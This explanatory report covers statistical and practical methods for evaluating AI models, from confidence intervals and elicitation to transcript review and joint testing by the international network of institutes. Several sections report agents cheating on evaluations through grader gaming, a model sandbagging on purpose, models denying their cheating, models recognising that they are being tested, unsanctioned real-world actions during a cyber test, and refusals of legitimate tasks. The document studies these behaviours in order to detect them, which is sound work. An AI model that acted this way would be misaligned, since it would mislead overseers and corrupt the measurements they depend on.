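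Tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated trials of the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic task, they were less consistent on any one question, and their scores varied less between questions. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from new questions on the penguin task, while repeated trials would help more on the logic task.

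### Where the assumptions fail

NIST's favorable findings apply to generalized linear mixed models that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions fit the data. NIST adds that evaluators can check some of those assumptions, and that these checks can expose problems in a benchmark's design.

Estimates of generalized accuracy, including simple averages, make sense only if the test questions resemble a random sample from the wider class, which no formula can guarantee. Benchmark writers choose their questions, often picking hard ones. If the benefits agency took all 200 questions from January, when residents ask about year-end income, even a perfect calculation would give it the wrong interval for July.

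The standard GLMM also assigns each question one difficulty, shared by all AI models. Contamination violates this assumption because it can make a question easy for one model but not for the rest. So does specialization, if one model is strong in chemistry and another in physics. Evaluators can add terms for such patterns, but only if they already suspect them.

Test questions also often come in groups. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. The test therefore provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading benchmark, using Anthropic's models. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for the groups. A GLMM needs another random effect for the passage, or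 it will also understate the standard error.

The number of AI models tested also matters, because their answers are used to estimate how difficult each question is. Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that related methods can mislead when there are few models or when the models' abilities do not follow a bell curve. NIST had 22 models, but an agency choosing between two would have very little data for estimating difficulty.

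None of these intervals covers a change in the test conditions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompting method, a computing budget and a grader on a certain date. If a language model does the grading and favors one system's style, asking more questions will only measure that bias more precisely. *Ask Which, Not How Good* proposes using more graders to address this.

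### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

People often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, and conclude that there is no real difference if they do. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method of evaluation, recommends a version of this rule in which evaluators declare a difference only when the intervals do not overlap.

The rule is too strict. Suppose Model A answers 83% of 1,000 questions correctly and Model B answers 87% of a separate 1,000. Their 95% intervals are about 81% to 85% for Model A and 85% to 89% for Model B, and before rounding they overlap by a fraction of a point. But the standard error of the difference is

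√(0.83 × 0.17/1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The 4-point gap is 2.5 times its standard error. If the models were equally accurate, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one comparison in a hundred (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 to 7.1 points.

The overlap rule fails because it allows for both scores being far off in opposite directions, which is unlikely. In this example, the intervals stop overlapping only if the gap exceeds 4.4 points, but a gap of 3.1 points is enough for significance. An evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between the scores.

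### Paired tests on the same questions

A better design gives both models the same questions. The evaluator subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each question, then calculates the average difference and its standard error. If both models fail a hard question, the difference is zero, so the question's difficulty no longer adds noise.

Suppose Models A and B take the same 1,000 questions and again score 83% and 87%. Both models are right on 800 of the questions and both are wrong on 100. Only Model A is right on 30, and only Model B is right on 70. The standard error of the difference falls from 1.6 points to 1.0, so the gap is four times the standard error. With the same pattern of answers, 400 shared questions would give about the same p-value as 1,000 separate questions for each model.

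Pairing also makes repeated trials far more useful. Two models might both have the variances from the 83-of-100 example and largely agree on which questions are hard, with a correlation of 0.9 between their success rates. On 100 separate questions each, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 5.3 points with one trial per question and 4.6 with ten. On 100 shared questions, it would be 3.2 and 1.7 points. Pairing removes most of the variance between questions, so the remaining noise comes mainly from models answering the same question inconsistently, which repeated trials reduce.

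Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing and runs each problem once. Either pairing or averaging repeated trials lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

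If the benefits agency runs its 200 questions five times, it should average the five marks for each question before comparing the models. Treating the 1,000 marks as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. The agency also needs to keep the marks for every question, because nobody can run a paired test from two published averages alone.

Even with these gains, small tests are inadequate for detecting small differences. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions and with pairing, an evaluator needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Many specialized benchmarks have fewer than 200 questions.

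### The UK institute's Bayesian method

The UK AI Security Institute published its approach nine months before NIST. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) proposes hierarchical Bayesian models, which belong to the same statistical family as NIST's GLMM. The models are called hierarchical because they follow the layers in evaluation data, in which attempts belong to questions, questions to benchmarks, and benchmarks to broad domains such as coding or reasoning.

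In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator first states which values are plausible, in a distribution called a prior, and then updates it with the test results. The evaluator can then state directly how probable a range of values is. If the prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, a score of 83 out of 100 implies about a three-in-four chance that the true accuracy exceeds 80%. Someone deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold can use that figure more easily than an interval from 74% to 89%.

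A simplified version of the method's first example is

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = g_j

g_j ~ Normal(m, s²)

Here correct_j is the number of right answers among the n_j questions in domain j, and p_j is the chance of answering one correctly. On the log-odds scale, g_j is the model's performance in that domain, m is its overall performance, and s measures how much performance varies across domains. Both m and s have priors.

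The last line produces partial pooling, which means that the estimate for a domain with few questions relies partly on data from the other domains. The method pulls an extreme score based on ten questions toward the overall average but hardly moves one based on thousands. This makes estimates more stable when data are scarce, which is the situation the UK researchers mainly designed the method for. They say it works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

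### When the two approaches disagree

With plenty of data, Bayesian and conventional methods give almost the same intervals. In the UK institute's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its coding accuracy at 47%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%. Luettgau and colleagues observe that the conventional error bars are much narrower, but those bars show only one standard error. A conventional 95% interval for the coding score would run from 44% to 50%.

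The overall score does differ. A plain average over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning, where the model's accuracy was 84%. HiBayES gives roughly two-thirds, midway between the scores for the two domains, because it counts each domain equally rather than each question. Both figures are valid, and an evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results. An evaluator could also weight the domains equally without Bayesian methods, by averaging the two domain scores.

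Disagreements can be larger when data are scarce, because the prior then has more influence. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior puts most of its weight on values of s below 0.2, which implies that domains differ by only a few percentage points. The actual difference was 37 points, but the prior had little effect because there were thousands of answers. If the model had instead answered 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, the same prior would have made the two estimates nearly equal and hidden a real difference. The UK researchers recommend simulating results from the prior before using it, which should reveal a prior as narrow as this one.

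The two institutes' examples also compare models differently. HiBayES users check whether the models' intervals overlap, which can miss real differences for the reason given above. If one interval lies entirely inside the other, they conclude that the models perform equally well. This conclusion can be badly wrong when one model has answered far fewer questions. A model with 16 right out of 20 has an interval from about 58% to 92%, which contains the interval of a model that scored 87% on 1,000 questions, yet the first model could be 20 points worse. A safer Bayesian procedure is to calculate the distribution of the difference and check whether nearly all of it falls within a margin the evaluator chose beforehand.

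HiBayES adds most on agent tests. The UK researchers ran four models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. The researchers found that a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own chance of success, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. This pattern also means that nearly all the variance lies between tasks, so an evaluator who can run 200 more attempts should usually run them on new tasks.

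### What the methods cost a small evaluator

Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian calculations cost a negligible amount compared with running the AI models. The larger expenses are extra trials and staff who understand the statistics.

A Wilson interval takes one line of code, and a paired comparison takes a spreadsheet with one row per question. Free software can help with larger comparisons. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and grouped questions, and its developers say that every method in it is decades old. These tools are enough for the benefits agency, which has two models and 200 questions. An evaluator with only a few dozen questions should use a Bayesian version of the paired test, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the conventional version gives intervals that are too narrow on small samples.

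A GLMM requires several trials per question, preferably many AI models, and someone who can tell whether its assumptions fit. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of the NIST report, describes the method as most suitable when the benchmark is not very large, when there are many models to compare, or when the evaluator wants to know which questions are hard and where the variation comes from. These conditions are more typical of a government institute or a company that maintains a leaderboard than of a buyer.

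HiBayES requires more judgment from the evaluator, who has to choose and defend the priors, run a simulation that draws thousands of samples, and check that it has settled on a stable answer. The UK institute offers a free software package, but its researchers rate the quality control as highly demanding. They give the same rating to conventional t-tests, which always produce an answer, with no warning when their assumptions fail.

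The extra work is easiest to justify when each result is expensive. The UK researchers note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. At $300 an attempt, adding 20 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $60,000, while a few days of a statistician's time would cost much less. Better intervals may not improve decisions, however. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the developers of evalstats, another free tool, ask whether people would ignore the uncertainty even if the statistics were sound. They have not yet tested this with users.

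## How evaluators draw out a model's abilities and check its transcripts

Two competent teams can give the same model the same questions and report scores of 45% and 65%, each with a correctly calculated confidence interval, because they test the model differently. The first team might ask each question once, in plain words, and cut the model off after a fixed amount of text, which measures roughly what a casual user would get. The second might spend a week improving its instructions to the model, give it a tool for running code, and let it check and correct its work, which measures what a skilled user with time and money could get.

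Faults in a test can cause the same kind of gap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several testing groups. Adding a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%, and a scoring bug in one benchmark led testers to underestimate a model by 16%. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a gap comes from a fault or from a difference in method. They also need to know how each team tuned its test and what the model did during it.

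### The elicitation protocol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist for the tuning stage. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Evaluators can write prompts that break a task into steps, add tools such as a command line, or generate several answers and pick the best. They can also build a scaffold, a program that takes the model through repeated rounds of action and revision. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

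Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline so that they can measure what each technique adds. They also run a pilot study, fix gross failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They report both the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The institute also considers whose abilities it is trying to imitate, since a lone criminal and a well-funded group differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

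The institute's priority is to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities. Tuning on the questions behind the final score causes the opposite error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which refers to the UK protocol in its own guide for outside testers, recommends three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of two to five questions, for experimenting by hand and reading the answers closely;
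- a tuning set with 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, for the final score only.

The benefits agency in the earlier example might use 4 of its 200 questions to explore and 146 to tune, and keep 50 for the final score. Nobody should look at those 50 during tuning. If the agency rewrites its instructions after a disappointing result, those 50 become tuning questions and it needs new ones for the final score.

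Suppose the agency skips the split and tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 50 questions. With every version, the model has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly. The scores will still vary by luck, and the highest of the 20 will average about 73%. If the agency reports that score, it will overstate the model's accuracy by about 13 points, because the same instructions would score about 60% on 50 new questions. Luck matters less when a model answers consistently, but tuning also inflates scores because someone who has seen a question tends to write instructions that help with it.

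The split makes the final score less precise. If the model answers 42 of the 50 evaluation questions correctly, or 84%, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 92%. The same percentage on all 200 questions would give 78% to 88%. The Network calls its proportions a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than its share of the total. An evaluator with 5,000 questions could tune on a few hundred. An agency that has 200 questions and plans to compare only two or three prompts would probably do better to reverse the proportions, since it needs few questions for tuning and could use the rest to make the final score more precise.

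### Settings that move the score

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before answering. The Network notes that higher effort generally costs more and improves performance, especially in subjects such as advanced mathematics. A test that runs one model at high effort and another at low effort is therefore partly comparing the settings as well as the models.

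The number of attempts can matter even more. Under the pass@k measure, a question counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that all five attempts succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. Pass@k is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who needs to succeed only once, while requiring every attempt to succeed is better for assessing a customer service agent that has to get every case right.

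The serving provider, the company whose computers run the model, can also affect the result. Providers differ in how much text they let a model take in, and some use quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's internal numbers less precisely. To catch such differences, the Network advises evaluators to compare early results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. But two to five questions can reveal only a serious fault, so a larger trial run is safer.

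Evaluators should also state whether the model's safeguards were on, and why. The UK institute tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet, so that it can learn what a criminal could extract. This approach is risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

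### What a larger budget reveals

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and most tests of agents limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK institute measured what happens when evaluators raise that limit. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They gave each model far more tokens than most published tests allow, replaced old parts of long transcripts with summaries so that the model could keep working, and let it submit new answers repeatedly.

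| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
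| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to their high starting limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising early even though the usual limit is low. The institute's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

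Repeated submissions also inflate the scores. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Someone asking a model a factual question usually has no such feedback to give it, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the model performs in ordinary use.

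Low token limits can hide cybersecurity abilities that matter to governments. The UK institute and the security company Irregular tested models on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A full evaluation costs much more because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

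Low token limits also distort estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On its cyber tasks, AISI estimated that the leading models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million, both at an 80% success rate. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed limit also hides some of the progress between generations. Among models released over the previous year, the estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

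The institute therefore recommends plotting the score against the token limit. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A small evaluator could do a simple version by recording how many tokens the model used to solve each task. If many successes come just before the cutoff, the limit is probably too low.

### Reading the transcripts

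A transcript, or log, records the instructions, the model's answers and tool commands, error messages and any written reasoning from a test run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for analyzing large numbers of transcripts. The team included researchers from the UK institute and CAISI.

Reviewers should deal with faults in the test environment first, because these can make a capable model look weak. Typical signs are missing software, timeouts and ambiguous instructions. In the model's own behavior, reviewers look for refusals, changes of goal partway through a task, and repeated calls to a tool that has already failed. Reviewers can't read every transcript, so they pick those most likely to reveal a problem. A success after very few steps may mean the model found a shortcut. When a model solves hard tasks but fails easy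 ones, the easy ones may be broken.

The researchers' worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. They read some of the failures and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few of these cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then built a scanner, an automated tool for finding patterns in logs, that used a language model to sort transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, persistent refusal, and indirect refusal, in which the agent avoids the task without saying so.

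A scanner can make mistakes too, so the researchers compared its output with human labels on 400 samples. It matched the human label 99.0% of the time across the four groups. On the simpler question of whether the model had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged transcripts that are real refusals with the share of real refusals that the scanner flags, and a perfect score is 1. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and the researcher supplied the labels directly. For subjective qualities such as tone or harmfulness, the team recommends several human raters, ideally ones who cannot see the scanner's answers.

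Rare behavior is harder to check. Suppose 5 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating. A scanner that flags nothing is 99.5% accurate but misses all 5. One that catches all 5 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 15 flags, of which 10 are false. A person can read 15 transcripts in an afternoon, so the second scanner is useful despite its false alarms. To find out whether it is missing cases, the evaluator also has to read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

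After reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and declared a task unsolvable, then compared the revised scanner with their validation set again. This is a small example of the tuning problem, because labels that prompted a revision are no longer an independent check on it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final version, where possible, on transcripts that were not used to refine it.

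### When half the tasks are wrong

Kirgis and colleagues, including researchers from Princeton and the UK institute, reviewed transcripts from the airline section of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark in which Princeton researchers had already found grading mistakes. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were removed.

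These averages imply that the models scored less than 2% on the faulty tasks, so the scoring counted errors in the benchmark as model failures. But the corrected score may be somewhat too high. The search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, which makes it better at finding answers wrongly marked as failures than those wrongly marked as successes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about equally well on the corrected tasks, but the transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pushed for refunds or upgrades that the policy did not allow. An airline choosing between the models would care more about this than about a small difference in accuracy.

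Better benchmarks would have prevented many of the τ-bench errors, but they cannot replace transcript review, because test designers cannot foresee every shortcut that a capable agent will find. A more serious objection to transcript review is that if language models read the transcripts, someone has to evaluate those models too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. That is plausible for refusals but less so for subtle deception, where people may disagree about the right label.

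### Agents that exploit flaws in a test

CAISI reviewed transcripts from its own past evaluations to look for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results in late 2025, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. They divide cases into solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

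On Cybench, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded by cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the figures were 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. On an internal CAISI benchmark about exploiting known security flaws, the figure for grader gaming was 4.8%. These are all lower bounds, since the review may have missed cases. A rate of 0.3% is too small to matter in most comparisons, but 4.8% could reverse a ranking if one model cheats and the other doesn't.

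Other testers have seen larger effects. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment by Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% after the company blocked a website that hosted many benchmark answers. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating tried to cheat in some cyber tests. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, while CAISI counted successes, so their rates are not comparable. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often.

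Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the UK researchers questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge them and described the behavior as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. The institute therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

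CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" automated reviewers that flag too much, then using human judgments to refine the reviewers' instructions. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution to each task, and it combines several models' verdicts to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes.

CAISI also now runs coding evaluations offline and, in cyber evaluations, restricts internet access to software installation and approved sites. Cutting off access completely would also have blocked legitimate work, such as consulting documentation. CAISI found that its written rules were too loose in some places and too strict in others. One overly strict rule banned looking up any additional information about a security flaw, although human researchers routinely download and inspect the affected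 software. Clearer rules reduced false alarms from the automated reviewers.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens external validity. It can also defeat elicitation, because prompt tuning will not reliably measure an ability that a model is deliberately hiding. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for scoring too well on physics questions, so it should answer some incorrectly.

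Evaluators can remove obvious cues that a model is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. Evaluators can also use scanners to search transcripts for remarks about tests, scenarios or safety research. Dubois and colleagues give an example of a scanner that records whether a model seemed aware of the test, whether it said so only in its private reasoning, and which details made it suspicious.

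The Network advises evaluators to report any such remarks alongside the results and discuss how they might affect validity. It also warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem. So if a model mentions a test in 3% of transcripts, it recognized the test in at least 3% of them and possibly many more.

Comparing those 3% with the rest would not show how awareness changes behavior either, because the tasks that prompt such remarks may differ in other ways. A better experiment would run the same tasks with and without a particular cue, but it would measure only the effect of that cue, since a model might recognize both versions as tests.

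Some of the advice on cheating makes this problem worse. In its improved instructions, CAISI warns agents that if they break a certain rule, "your attempt will be judged a failure". The warning is fair and clear, but it also reveals that the agent is being graded. That is usually acceptable when measuring maximum ability, but an evaluator studying how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching should build the restriction into the environment instead, for example by blocking a website without mentioning it.

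### Inspect and the power of defaults

Much of this advice is built into software that evaluators use. AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, as open source in April 2024. Inspect sends questions to a model, runs the model's tools, grades the answers and stores the logs in a standard format. McFadyen and colleagues used it for their study of token limits, and CAISI's guidance cites Inspect's controls over which websites an agent can reach. A companion program, Inspect Scout, runs scanners over the stored logs and compares the scanners' output with human labels.

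When a model attempts each question several times, Inspect automatically averages the attempts for each question before averaging across questions. This avoids treating repeated attempts as independent questions.

Other practices depend on the people who write the tests, because anyone who later runs a benchmark inherits their choices. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* sets rules for a public collection of benchmarks built on the Inspect framework. For right-or-wrong questions, a benchmark should report at least the accuracy and its standard error. A benchmark's code should control any random shuffling and load a fixed version of the questions, so that a later edit cannot silently change the test. Contributors should also have a capable model attempt the tasks to confirm that the time and message limits are sufficient.

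Inherited choices can go out of date, however. A token limit that was generous for a model released in 2025 may cut off a newer model that can use ten times as many, so users should repeat that check with each new generation.

Grading by language models also needs work that the software cannot do alone. Inspect Evals recommends starting with 50 to 100 answers graded by people or by a stronger reference model, and provides an optional tool that uses those grades to correct the scores. The software cannot detect whether a team tuned its prompts on the questions used for its final score unless the team recorded what it tried and on which questions.

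## What the international network of institutes has agreed

A government that wants to rely on another country's test results needs to know how much differences in prompts, token limits and grading rules affect those results. The Network's members studied this by testing the same models in three joint exercises, and then began to write down common practice.

| | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
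|---|---|---|---|
| **Leads** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| **Models** | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four main models, unnamed |
| **Tasks** | Math, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| **Languages** | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| **Other members that ran models** | None recorded | Australia | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

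### One model, three sets of scores

The pilot took place in October and November 2024. The network's members knew that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for leading models, but they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing, not about the model.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 94.8% in the UK's test, 96.4% in the American one and 89.9% in Singapore's. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

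On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US wrote and refined more detailed instructions, had the model reason before answering, and got 82.7. The reported margins of error, 0.4 points for the UK and 0.3 for the US, were much smaller than the 9.4-point gap between their scores for the same model, so a reader who saw only the UK result could have overestimated its precision.

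The teams concluded that small differences in method can have large effects and that evaluators should settle their methods before testing, for instance by registering their plans. They also found it useful to report the range of scores that different prompts produce.

Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the prompts may account for some of the gap.

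### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

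Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking, but the models did worse in English than in other languages on privacy. Each result came from a single run.

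The exercise also tested a language model as the grader. In six of the ten languages, its grades differed from those of human reviewers on more than 5% of answers. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The usual cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

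The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary, said that these disagreements were most common in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures don't fit that explanation well, since Japanese had the highest rate and Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5%. Differences between reviewers may be part of the reason, because each language had its own reviewers, often only a few, and a strict team will disagree with a lenient grader more often. The exercise cannot separate the effect of the reviewers from that of training data.

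Translation also caused problems. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers in the legal and cultural context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer did not break Canadian law. Vij and colleagues concluded that evaluators should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

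A smaller strand, led by the UK, tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. This time the members agreed on prompts at the start and all used Inspect, which saved them much of the work they had needed to do after the pilot to reconcile their results.

### Agents, and passes that mean different things

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was innocent but an agent could easily handle it unsafely, such as a request to send a document to one of two people with the same name.

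*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These figures are hard to interpret because they combine two kinds of task. An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it and an innocent task by completing it safely, so an agent that refused everything would pass all the harmful tasks and fail all the innocent ones. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. France's team advised reporting results for each kind of task separately.

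A model can appear safer because it is less capable. On the data-leak tasks, the weaker model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's reviewers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions written in Farsi, and they expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Automated graders did worse than in the previous exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% interval of about 8 points on either side, so most of the differences between languages deserve little weight.

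The UK led the other strand, on hacking, and ran its tests with Australia. The EU AI Office also helped run them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The three members gave two open models the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time.

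Most changes made little difference. A higher temperature reduced one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged, although the report's closing summary swaps the two models. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. That result has not held for the stronger models in the UK institute's cyber tests, described earlier. Seah and colleagues had warned that it might not, and they recommend finding the point of diminishing returns before each full test.

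They also found faults in the tests themselves. A keyword search turned up signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

### Who did the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all of them. The published reports do not show Canada or Kenya running a model in any. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guide.

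The study argues that a country can contribute a great deal to joint tests without becoming able to run its own. It proposes that every participant should get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. National wealth does not fully explain the division, since Canada was in much the same position as Kenya. The evidence comes from published reports, which may cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and it cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. But it suggests that a few institutes have most of the network's experience of running tests.

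The United States did not take part in the third exercise, though the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists it among the participants in the Network's meeting that July. The United States was more prominent in the next stage.

### What members agreed in San Diego

CAISI hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025. On February 13, 2026, members published the results as eight areas of consensus and five open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said it reflected much of CAISI's own work, including the draft guide to benchmark tests.

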